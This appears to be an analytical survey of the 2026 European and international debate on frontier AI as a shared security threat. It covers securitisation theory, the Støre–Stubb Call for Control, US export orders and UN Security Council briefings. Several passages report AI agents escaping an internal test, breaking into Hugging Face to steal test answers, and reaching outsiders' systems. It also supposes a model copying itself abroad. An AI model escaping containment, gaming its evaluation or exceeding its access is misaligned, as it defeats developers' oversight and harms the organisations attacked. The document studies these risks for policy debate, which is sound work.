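# Advanced AI as a shared threat to the free world: the European and international debate

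## What it means to call AI a shared security threat

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist or are in development at a given time. In 2026, heads of government, legislators and security analysts on several continents described these models as a danger that countries face together, but they do not all mean the same danger. Some fear that the models could act against the intentions of the people responsible for them. Others fear an enemy that has the models. Many Europeans fear an ally that owns the models and can switch them off.

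In September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was concerned about the technology itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at the American AI company Anthropic, had just warned publicly about the speed of development. Støre told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) carried the interview. In his comparison, the danger is that manufacturers lose control of their products, regardless of who buys them. Within a week, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, had launched an appeal to other leaders. The appeal aimed to keep the most advanced models under humanity's control, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

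American officials that summer saw China, rather than AI itself, as the threat. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast America as the "superhero" and China as the "supervillain" of the contest over AI. Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named China getting ahead as America's biggest risk in the field. Both remarks appear in Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). The fullest version of this fear appeared earlier, in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of a 2024 essay series. In it, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence, meaning AI that would exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could give its owner a military lead like the US-led coalition's over Iraq in 1991, when the ground war lasted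 100 hours. He argued that a dictator who got it first could dominate other countries and make the regime permanent at home, because robotic police and soldiers would not mutiny.

The fear of an ally has a basis in recent events. In mid-June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". To be sure of complying, the company shut both models off for all its customers, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. The order applied by citizenship, regardless of alliances, so it treated a Norwegian engineer the same as a Chinese one. Days later the leaders of the G7 countries met, and Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) described America's allies as unsettled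 on arrival. Access returned after two weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). AI researchers normally use that word for a system that does what its developers intend, but Lutnick used it to refer to the interests of one country.

Observers disagree about how much to read into the episode. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, considers the European reaction overblown. On this account, the administration had heard of an alleged jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and used export controls because it had no other tool. Reiners adds that a White House bent on coercing allies could find ways that do less damage to its own most profitable companies. This is a fair point about motive, but it does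 less to answer the worry about what Washington is able to do, because a single letter from a government department was enough.

The three fears need to be distinguished because their remedies conflict. Fear of AI itself calls for including every developer of frontier AI in the same arrangement, even Chinese laboratories, while fear of China calls for keeping those laboratories behind. A European ministry that wants a safeguard against Washington needs a second source of AI, and Reiners thinks cheap Chinese models may prove irresistible for that purpose.

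In practice, people hold more than one of these fears at once. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026), Nordic and Baltic ministers meeting in Copenhagen in November 2026 heard that Norway would make the safety of frontier AI its main focus when it chairs their digital cooperation in 2027, and they adopted a joint statement on overreliance on a few providers of critical digital services. Aschenbrenner talks of victory but also fears AI itself, and he wants a lead over China partly so that American laboratories can slow down at a dangerous moment, perhaps by six months. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio started from the fear of AI itself, warning in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that nobody can guarantee control over AI with superhuman abilities, but he also gave the protection of democracy and human rights as a reason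 to act.

### Who builds frontier AI

The strongest AI models sold to the public come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China comes next, though the size of the gap depends on the measure used.

China is far behind the United States in chips. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, a panel of the US Congress that favours tighter controls, concluded in April 2026 that the United States and its allies still hold the key chokepoints. According to the committee, China has some of the world's best AI engineers but cannot make frontier AI chips at the scale, yield or sophistication it needs, so it depends on foreign cloud computing. The gap is much smaller in finished models. The South China Morning Post, covering a hearing of the same committee that month, described an early American lead that Chinese firms such as DeepSeek had begun to close. Reiners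 calls the leading Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) comparable in performance to American ones and much cheaper to run. That slightly overstates their performance, since Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) put the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

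A three-month lead poses a difficulty for Aschenbrenner's argument. In 2024 he contrasted a lead of two years with a lead of two months and judged that the shorter one would leave no margin for safety. Raschka's comparison covers only released models, and American laboratories have stronger ones in house, so the true lead may be longer, though it is still much closer to two months than to two years.

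Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified that Chinese policymakers are building up every layer of AI technology, from chips and computing infrastructure to models and applications, but are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities). Aschenbrenner's scenario begins when Beijing "wakes up" to that goal, which, if Chan is right, had not happened as of spring 2026.

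Europe is mostly a customer for AI built elsewhere. *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU?*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), reports that companies in the EU attracted about $76 billion of private capital for AI between 2013 and 2023, against $486 billion in the United States. It recommends that the EU concentrate on applications in particular industries. The EU still has two sources of influence. It wrote the AI Act, the first comprehensive binding law on AI, which companies must follow if they want to sell there. And the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips, so Europe is one of the allies in the committee's sentence about chokepoints and can also withhold technology.

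### Collective security and collective defence

Collective security and collective defence sound alike but are very different arrangements. Collective security aims to include every state, and its members treat a threat to one of them as the concern of all, even when the threat comes from another member. The League of Nations was based on this principle, and the United Nations still is, at least on paper. Under collective defence, a group of states promise to defend one another against outsiders, as NATO members do.

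Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai discovers that a model has broken out of its test environment and is copying itself to servers abroad. Under a collective security arrangement for AI, China would owe the other members a prompt warning, and they would owe China help, along with any inspections agreed beforehand. If there were no such arrangement and the democracies had formed an alliance to stay ahead of China, an official in Beijing who reported the escape would also be showing rival governments how capable the model is. The official would therefore have a strong reason to keep quiet until it was too late. If the laboratory were in California, American officials would have the same reason to hide the escape from China. A universal arrangement has to include the rival the alliance was formed against, as a member with rights, including the right to ask questions about American laboratories.

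Aschenbrenner calls an international treaty on safety "fanciful". He argues that any two governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also see that falling months behind might mean falling behind for good, and each would expect the other to break out of it. He hopes instead for an alliance of democracies with a healthy lead, which the United States would use to enforce safety norms on everyone else. His model is nuclear non-proliferation, which he describes as an American achievement backed by American military power. But the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty together, as rivals, when neither could have imposed it alone.

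Collective security has a poor record. The United States never joined the League of Nations. Japan did, but invaded Manchuria in 1931. The League eventually condemned the invasion but committed no member to act against it, and Japan left. Such a system works when the strongest states join and are willing to act, which is hard to achieve. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the appeal that Støre and Stubb launched, asks UN member states to explore an international institution for AI. Neither the United States nor China had signed it at its launch. Alliances, by contrast, already have staff and budgets. NATO has included AI in its framework on "emerging and disruptive technologies", as China-US Focus, a commentary site on US-China relations, notes.

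Neither collective defence nor collective security is well suited to countries that fear an ally. NATO's mutual defence clause deals with armed attack, so it gives Denmark or Canada no remedy when the US government withdraws a commercial service. Collective security in principle covers harm by one member to another, but no one has yet proposed an institution that would treat the loss of access to a chatbot as a breach of the peace. The United States also has a veto in the UN Security Council.

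### Who belongs to the "free world"

Calling AI a shared threat raises the question of who shares it. One answer is "the free world", a term that began as an anti-fascist slogan. The historian Peter Slezkine, in The New Republic's *What Happened to the "Free World"?*, traces it to 1938, when a group of French writers and politicians founded a magazine called *Monde libre* to bring democracies closer together. In 1942 the American vice president, Henry Wallace, described the war as a fight between a slave world and a free one. During the Cold War the same contrast was applied to a new enemy, the Soviet Union. NSC-68, a major internal statement of US foreign policy from 1950, set the free world against the Soviet "slave society". The National Interest's *The Case for Questioning U.S. Leadership* points out that American presidents of those years claimed to lead the Free World rather than the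 West.

The term "free world" was useful because, unlike "the West", it was not tied to a rough location. West Germany joined formally through a 1952 convention, but in Slezkine's account American policymakers counted every non-communist country as a member, whatever its form of government. The network of "free world alliances" included Iran, Iraq and Pakistan, and France won support for its colonial war in Indochina on the ground that it was defending the free world there. Patten (2021), the last British governor of Hong Kong, would like the idea revived but concedes that the term sometimes covered countries that were "anything but free", such as Mediterranean states under unelected generals. Many newly independent states in Asia and Africa rejected membership, which American leaders attributed to false consciousness.

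By the early 1970s the phrase "free world" had almost vanished from government documents. China and the Soviet Union had fallen out, which undermined the idea of a single slave world, and Western Europe had begun to conduct its own foreign policy. Ronald Reagan later revived some of the rhetoric, but the phrase's real return came with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when Volodymyr Zelensky, Joe Biden and Boris Johnson all appealed to the free world within about a week. In *The Trouble With the Free World*, Slezkine thought the revival was a bad idea because the claim to lead the free world had constrained American policymakers from the late 1940s to the mid-1960s in ways they never intended.

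Since then, the United States' own place in the free world has come into doubt. In May 2026, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, said he had considered the United States "a natural leader of the free world" since childhood, then called for a new alliance of democracies that could stand up to it if necessary. DPA's *Ex-NATO chief urges new democratic alliance amid Trump-era uncertainty* (2026) reported the proposal a month before the order to Anthropic.

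In writing about AI, the phrase "free world" is rarer than the idea. Aschenbrenner uses it, writing that the free world's "very survival" is at stake. The same essay uses "free world", "alliance of democracies" and "America and her allies" interchangeably. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, prefers "free nations". The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) refers to "trusted allies and partners". The Finnish president's office wrote of humanity, and the Call that Støre and Stubb drafted does not mention a free world. Describing AI as a threat *to the free world* therefore already leans towards the fear of an enemy, since an AI out of control would threaten all countries, democratic or not.

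Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips and infrastructure for AI, is the nearest thing to a membership list for the free world, but a country does not have to be free to join. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Hudson Institute (2026) recorded Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as the eighth and ninth signatories. Both are monarchies without competitive national elections for their governments. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank on technology policy, counted 25 signatories by August 2026. During the Cold War, a country only had to be non-communist to count as part of the free world. Membership of Pax Silica seems to depend on what a country can contribute to the supply chain and whether Washington trusts it. The Emirates' foreign minister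 also signed the Call in September, so the same government has now joined a US-led coalition and endorsed an appeal addressed to every member of the United Nations.

Cold War non-alignment also has a successor in the AI debate. Before the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), from the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, urged states, companies and civil society to form a new "non-aligned" movement around open and resilient AI. The appeal came from Europe, where most countries had belonged to one of the two blocs during the Cold War.

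### How a danger becomes a security matter

A group of scholars in Copenhagen developed securitisation theory in the 1990s to explain the consequences of calling something a security threat. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Its central claim, as Guo and Zhang (2026) summarise it in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, is that an issue becomes a matter of security when somebody succeeds in presenting it as a threat to survival that calls for extraordinary measures.

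In securitisation theory, a speaker, usually one with some authority, declares a threat to something that must survive, such as a state, a people or a way of life. The theory calls this a securitising move. It succeeds only if an audience whose agreement counts, such as a parliament, an electorate or a set of allies, accepts the claim. The speaker then gains permission to do what ordinary politics would not allow, such as acting in secret, using emergency powers or suspending normal trade. Buzan and colleagues generally preferred to keep problems within ordinary politics, where people can argue about them.

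Moolenaar's opening statement at a June 2025 hearing is a convenient test case. The chairman asked, as a "defining question for this century", whether AI's future will "be led by free nations or by authoritarian regimes", and gave the Chinese Communist Party as the example (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025). The speaker has authority. The statement presents a threat to the leading position of free nations and, through it, to the American economy, military and diplomacy, which the chairman mentions next. The threat comes from a regime rather than from AI itself, which appears only as the prize. One element is weak on a strict reading, because losing the lead is not the same as ceasing to exist. Aschenbrenner closes that gap by adding the word "survival".

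Moolenaar was speaking to committee members of both parties and, indirectly, to the administration, which decides which chips American firms may sell to China. He was a very senior speaker using nearly the strongest language available, but the administration accepted only about half of his message. Later in 2025 it relaxed its controls on Nvidia chips because, Reiners reports, it believed that restricting sales to China would only hand the market to Huawei, China's domestic supplier. In April 2026 the committee was still complaining of gaps in policy and enforcement.

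The June 2026 order looks more like an exceptional measure than anything Moolenaar obtained. The order, sent by letter, cited national security and cut off every customer's access to two of the world's most advanced AI models. Yet hardly any public persuasion preceded it, and the allies who might have served as an audience learned of the threat and the measure at the same time. The theory was developed around speeches, so it applies less well when a government acts before trying to persuade an audience.

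Audiences abroad can also reject a claim that something is a security threat. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) gives the example of American efforts to present European reliance on Chinese AI hardware as such a threat. Their success depends on European firms, officials and publics, some of whom have used the hardware and found nothing wrong with it. The paper is conceptual. It identifies whose responses would need to be measured but does not measure them.

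The main criticism of securitisation theory is that it studies how people talk about danger without asking whether the danger is real. A scholar using it can describe a justified warning and a false alarm in identical terms, which is little use to a prime minister deciding whether to act. Defenders reply that the theory is meant to explain why some real dangers get emergency treatment and other, equally real ones don't, rather than to measure danger. Max takes a middle position, arguing that such framings "do not float free from material conditions" because some features of a technology make security talk about it easier to sustain. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, draws the practical conclusion that governments should take Anthropic's September warning seriously but not let it become a pretext for entrenching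 American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

That seems right, and it applies unevenly to the three fears. Claims about the machine can be checked technically. The Call cites AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and investigators can establish whether and how that happened. Claims about China can be checked only in part. Anyone can compare models and count chips, but the argument also depends on what the Chinese leadership would do with a lead, and Aschenbrenner admits he does not know its intentions. As for the ally, nobody disputes that the June order went out, but people disagree about what Washington would do next time, and it has so far declined to say. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went there to sign the Pax Silica declaration and asked for guaranteed access to American chips and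 models, but by Reiners's account he did not get it.

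## The view that advanced AI endangers every state and needs common oversight

A government that fears AI itself needs cooperation from every country whose companies build it, friendly or not. Yoshua Bengio made this point to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, describing a danger that crosses borders and that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The argument is that frontier AI could do severe harm, that the harm would cross borders, and that no state could contain it alone, so all states need common rules before a disaster happens. Several prime ministers and the heads of two leading AI companies accept some version of this argument, though they want quite different rules.

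### The premises and the objections to them

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so the claim that one could do severe harm rests on extrapolation. In the Council's September 2025 debate, for example, Bengio forecast that some systems could surpass most humans at most mental tasks in five to ten years (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). He also warned that scientists did not know how to design AI that always follows instructions.

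A year later, Bengio could cite a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform where developers share models. The agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human", Bengio told the ambassadors, according to The Next Web's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

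But those agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, which is far less serious than endangering states. Many people also suspect that companies talk about catastrophe to advertise how powerful their products are. Bengio acknowledged this suspicion and replied that independent experts had validated the behaviour. The victim, which has no reason to flatter OpenAI, also gives the same account. Models can therefore act outside the limits their developers set, but it is still unclear how bad the worst case could be. In 2025 Bengio asked governments only to plan for loss of control even if the "probability is small". That is enough to justify modest measures such as reporting accidents, but not halting development, because that decision depends heavily on how small the probability is.

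The premise about borders is the easiest to defend. National police and courts do not handle hackers from abroad very well, which weakens the objection that they could handle a runaway model the same way because every computer sits in some country. The July break-in already involved several countries, since an American company's models attacked a Franco-American company, which defended itself with a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. A pathogen designed with AI would spread across borders without any computer.

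States differ in how much they can do alone to contain the danger. Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, told the broadcaster NRK that diplomacy is the only option when a few companies in a few countries lead the research (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). That is true for Norway, but the United States has most of the leading companies on its territory and can do a lot by itself, as the June order to Anthropic showed. Washington cannot give such an order to a laboratory in China, though, and no government can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. The United States therefore needs at least China as a partner, but this premise alone does not show that it needs Norway.

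Supporters of common oversight therefore have to explain why *all* states should take part. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. But he directed his call for red lines (things AI should never be permitted to do) at countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). That group includes more than two countries but far fewer than the UN's 193 members. The case for including the rest is mostly the moral one that people who bear a risk should have a say in whether others take it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point at the Council when he argued that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according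 to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

A government gains little from a say in AI oversight if it cannot judge what a model does. At a July 2026 press briefing on the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, a journalist cited the panel's finding that countries without the capacity to test AI risk losing influence over the rules (United Nations, 2026). Universal oversight would therefore require richer states to share testers and expertise, and none of its supporters has yet estimated the cost of doing so.

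Speed is another difficulty. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes that many UN procedures date from the telegram era, and that the Council's permanent membership still reflects 1945. The Council met about ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which is quick for diplomacy, but agreeing on rules takes far longer than holding a meeting, and the leading models change every few months. The usual reply is that slowness is a reason to start early. Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, told UN News (2026) that "the cost of waiting is rising".

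### Cooper's comparison with Hiroshima

Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, wrote in an essay published by the think tank Chatham House on 6 July 2026 that AI could become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade". She argued that governments reached international agreement on nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima had shown everyone the bomb's "terrifying power", and that they must not wait for a similar catastrophe before agreeing on AI. Stan (2026), in *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*, adds that Cooper wanted the United States and China to take part in negotiations and expected AI to dominate foreign policy within two years.

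International agreement on nuclear weapons came long after Hiroshima. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, and the first treaty limiting nuclear tests followed in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was ready for signature only in 1968, by which time five countries had the bomb. The destruction of Hiroshima caused widespread fear, but it did not give the two rivals a reason to trust each other or a way to check what the other was doing. Since even that did not bring agreement quickly, a warning about a future AI disaster will probably achieve less.

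In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr tried Cooper's approach, urging Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to talk to Stalin about international control before the bomb was ready. They refused, largely because they had a lead and meant to keep it. An American official who expects to win the AI race could refuse for the same reason today.

Hiroshima is also the wrong kind of event for this comparison, because there a government deliberately used a weapon that worked as designed, which in AI terms would be misuse. The incidents of summer 2026 were accidents, so the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 is a closer match. Five months after it, states adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. They could move that fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and every government wanted warning of any future radioactive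 cloud. The conventions still fit Cooper's pattern of agreement after a disaster, but they suggest that a duty to report accidents is easier to get than a limit on what states may build.

States have sometimes agreed to ban weapons in advance. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed any there, and a 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before they had spread. In both cases governments gave up something that nobody yet depended on. Frontier AI earns its makers billions of dollars a year, so these precedents support banning a few specific uses better than general control.

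### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The Call that Jonas Gahr Støre and Alexander Stubb launched on 21 September 2026 is the nearest thing this view has to a common platform. In less than a page, the signatories affirm that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and make three demands, each addressed to a different party.

The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to assess the risks. Only a legislature can make testing mandatory, because a company can later drop any rule it sets for itself. The signatories do not commit their own legislatures to requiring such tests.

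Governments and regional organisations are to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and see that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This access addresses poorer states' worry about being unable to judge the models for themselves.

The third demand is for UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification (checking that commitments are kept without relying on trust) and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a defined level of AI ability at which extra safeguards or consultations are supposed to begin. The English text, which provides for a meeting when a threshold is crossed, is milder than the Norwegian summary that NRK carried from the agency NTB, which said the institution would summon states that cross the limits.

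Even the two initiators have different aims. Støre told NRK that the most advanced models must be developed at a pace that keeps them under control. Stubb described a choice between competing, cooperating and slowing development, and preferred cooperation. The Call cites warnings that development could outrun efforts to manage the risks, but none of its three demands concerns pace, which may explain how both could sign it.

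The President of Finland published a list of 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may be why Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Eleven of the 20 countries are European, including Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Denmark and Moldova. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The text stayed open for other leaders to endorse.

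Several of the signatories are not democracies. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies, and Kazakhstan has never held a presidential election that international observers judged free and fair. People who fear the technology itself can accept this, because a model that escapes its developers is as dangerous to a monarchy as to a democracy. The drawback is that "human direction, oversight and control" leaves open which humans should be in control, so a government that uses AI to watch its critics can sign without giving anything up.

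The missing signatories matter more. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the AI powers that did not sign. The absentees include the two countries whose companies build the strongest models and all five permanent members of the Security Council. Britain and France can't have disagreed with the general idea. France convened the Council on the same subject two days later, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Each country had its own initiative to promote, which may explain why it did not sign.

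NRK asked Micaelsen what an appeal would change. Micaelsen agreed that the question was fair and said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it has. This answer slightly understates the signatories' power, since the Commission enforces the AI Act and the Netherlands is home to ASML. But nothing in the Call suggests that they would use either as leverage.

### How the Security Council's language changed

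Britain chaired the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. James Cleverly, then British foreign secretary, said AI would "fundamentally alter every aspect of human life". China's delegate said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", and the American delegate warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The American warning concerned governments misusing AI, while the Chinese image at least allowed for people losing control of it.

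Since then, diplomats have mostly talked about weapons. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that tracks arms and disarmament, notes that policy on military AI grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons and that governments have paid more attention to other military uses since 2023. The United States was still sponsoring international discussion of AI in December 2024, when its secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired another Council meeting on the subject. The United Nations described the meeting as a "signature event" of the US presidency of the Council. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*, speakers weighed AI's opportunities against its risks, including cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

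By September 2025 it had turned against it. An American delegate told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts to assert centralised control over AI, and listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endanger progress. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* summarises that debate, in which speakers called AI a "double-edged sword". Secretary-General António Guterres set out four priorities:

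- human control over the use of force
- coherent regulation
- reliable information in conflicts
- a smaller gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries

Loss of control over frontier models was not on the list, but Bengio raised it as the last of three risks, after the concentration of power and malicious use.

European speakers that day mostly had Ukraine and Gaza in mind. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, said that algorithms and armed drones have no conscience to appeal to. Poland's Karol Nawrocki wanted AI as a "shield" against cyberattacks, most of which he blamed on Russia, and the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, asked colleagues to remember the opportunities. Greece's Kyriakos Mitsotakis came closest to the later argument, urging the Council to "govern the age of AI" as it had once dealt with nuclear weapons. African ministers worried instead that a few countries and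 companies would hold all the power, and that rules written by those same few would make this worse. Algeria's minister said that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its data storage and processing capacity, and that it refuses to become a "lab rat" for AI.

On 23 September 2026 France, which held the Council's presidency, convened its first meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wrote in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that France did so because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, although both companies had promised to secure them better. He added that it would be naive to think governments knew of every incident. The Council discussed what AI had done while its own developers were testing it. In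 2025 speakers had mostly asked how soldiers and hackers would use AI.

### What the company leaders and Bengio asked for

Three company heads and Bengio briefed the Council, and they agreed on less than the headlines suggested.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council that AI was the most important global security issue and named two main risks: misuse, for example by terrorists building biological weapons, and models that outgrow their developers' ability to control them. Amodei argued that both were serious enough for the Council and should not be left to economic and technology ministries, an almost textbook securitising move. The proposals were more modest. Amodei wanted governments to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, as The Next Web's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026) reported.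 Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* lists the other proposals: common standards for testing, better ways to evaluate models and verify the results, and international reporting of serious incidents.

The proposed ban would add little to international law, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits the weapons. But the convention has no inspectors. If rival states could agree on how to check that AI models refuse to help with a pathogen, they would have a means of verification, which the convention lacks, and some practice for agreements on harder subjects.

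Altman spoke more about who should set the rules for AI than about what the rules should be. "We could lose control of the future to AI," he told the Council, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). He and Amodei both asked the world to keep AI's power from being concentrated in one company or country. Altman said competing countries had cooperated over a powerful new technology before and must do so again. At the G7 summit in June he had asked for an "international forum" to draw up guardrails, Newsday (2026) reported, but he has been less specific about what those guardrails would forbid OpenAI to do.

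Bengio was much harder on the companies, which he said admit that their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". The laboratories say that competition forces them to keep going. Bengio answered that the race results from the companies' own choices: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He also called for licensing, under which a developer would need a government's permission. Amodei promised the Council that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, and repeated an appeal from 12 September for the industry to pace its development. Guterres has also called for "responsible pacing". But a company that promises to slow down as much as necessary also decides how much is necessary, and Anthropic made its promise after reporting four cases in which its models had reached outsiders' systems during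 tests.

Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, had the most direct experience of the danger and disagreed with the others about what it was. "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," he said, meaning the gap between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. His staff tried to use closed frontier models against the July attack, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the team, which then turned to the Chinese open model. He asked for mandatory incident disclosure, including full records of what the agents did. He also warned that science-fiction imagery and fear lead to poor decisions, according to The Next Web's *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (2026).

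Delangue runs a platform for open models, so his conclusion suits his business, just as Amodei's suits a company that sells closed ones. His account of the attack still counts against the assumption that AI is less dangerous when fewer people have access to powerful models, but it gives weaker support to his wider claim. Open tools helped against intruders on a computer network, where a defender can watch, block and repair. A defender against an engineered virus has no such options, and an open-weight model with its safeguards removed could help someone make such a virus.

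The European ministers accepted the companies' warnings. Ed Miliband, who had succeeded Cooper as British foreign secretary, said the executives were right to tell governments that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". He promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency and to seek a single set of global standards. Barrot compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said the international community must now regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. That is an optimistic reading of those years, for the same reasons that cause problems for Cooper's essay. A month later, he wrote that the meeting was the first step in an effort that would take time but was "irreversible".

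The United States opposed any global regulator, while China called for stronger rules and cross-border emergency cooperation. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group told the Associated Press that the UN was not in the driver's seat on AI "but it hasn't been kicked out of the car yet". The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) describes a Security Council that has repeatedly debated AI and issued statements. Three signatories of the Call (Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia) had seats on the Council that September, but any permanent member, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution.

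### From better defences to prohibition

People who accept that AI endangers every state still disagree about how much oversight is needed. The mildest position puts defences first. David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the Council in 2025 that the only way forward was "resilience", and Britain's AI minister has also stressed building defences. This approach is attractive because it makes hospitals and power grids safer against criminals, hostile states and runaway models alike. A government can adopt it without deciding which attacker is most likely or reaching an agreement with rivals. But defences have to keep up with every new model, and they protect least against what worries Bengio most, a system that is better than its human opponents at finding the gaps.

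The Call takes a middle position, close to Amodei's list, as does an appeal from September 2025. In that appeal, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked for international red lines by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted that turning the words into action would be difficult. A year later, three months before the deadline, the Call's signatories asked UN members to "explore" an institution and named no red lines.

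The most demanding campaigners want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, or at least to license its developers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. ControlAI, a campaign group in London, lobbies individual legislators to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and to back binding rules on the most powerful systems. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had done so. Parliamentarians are an audience of the kind securitisation theory describes, but signing a statement does not commit them to voting for exceptional measures.

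Both groups find the Call too weak. It does not mention superintelligence, and it would let a company build anything as long as it was tested before release. The July break-in is a problem for that approach because the agents escaped during an internal test, which is what such a rule would require. Licensing would let a government step in before a developer trains a dangerous model or tests it on a poorly isolated computer.

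Prohibition also has problems. A regulator would have to say in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, and even developers are often surprised by what a new model can do. A country that banned it alone would leave others free to build it, so the campaigners need the same agreement between Washington and Beijing that the Call has not secured, and on far more demanding terms. Støre and Stubb could fairly reply that a text proposing a ban would have attracted fewer than 20 countries. The campaigners could respond that 20 countries with no leading frontier laboratory among them had little to lose by signing something stronger.

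## The view that democracies must keep the lead and defend themselves together

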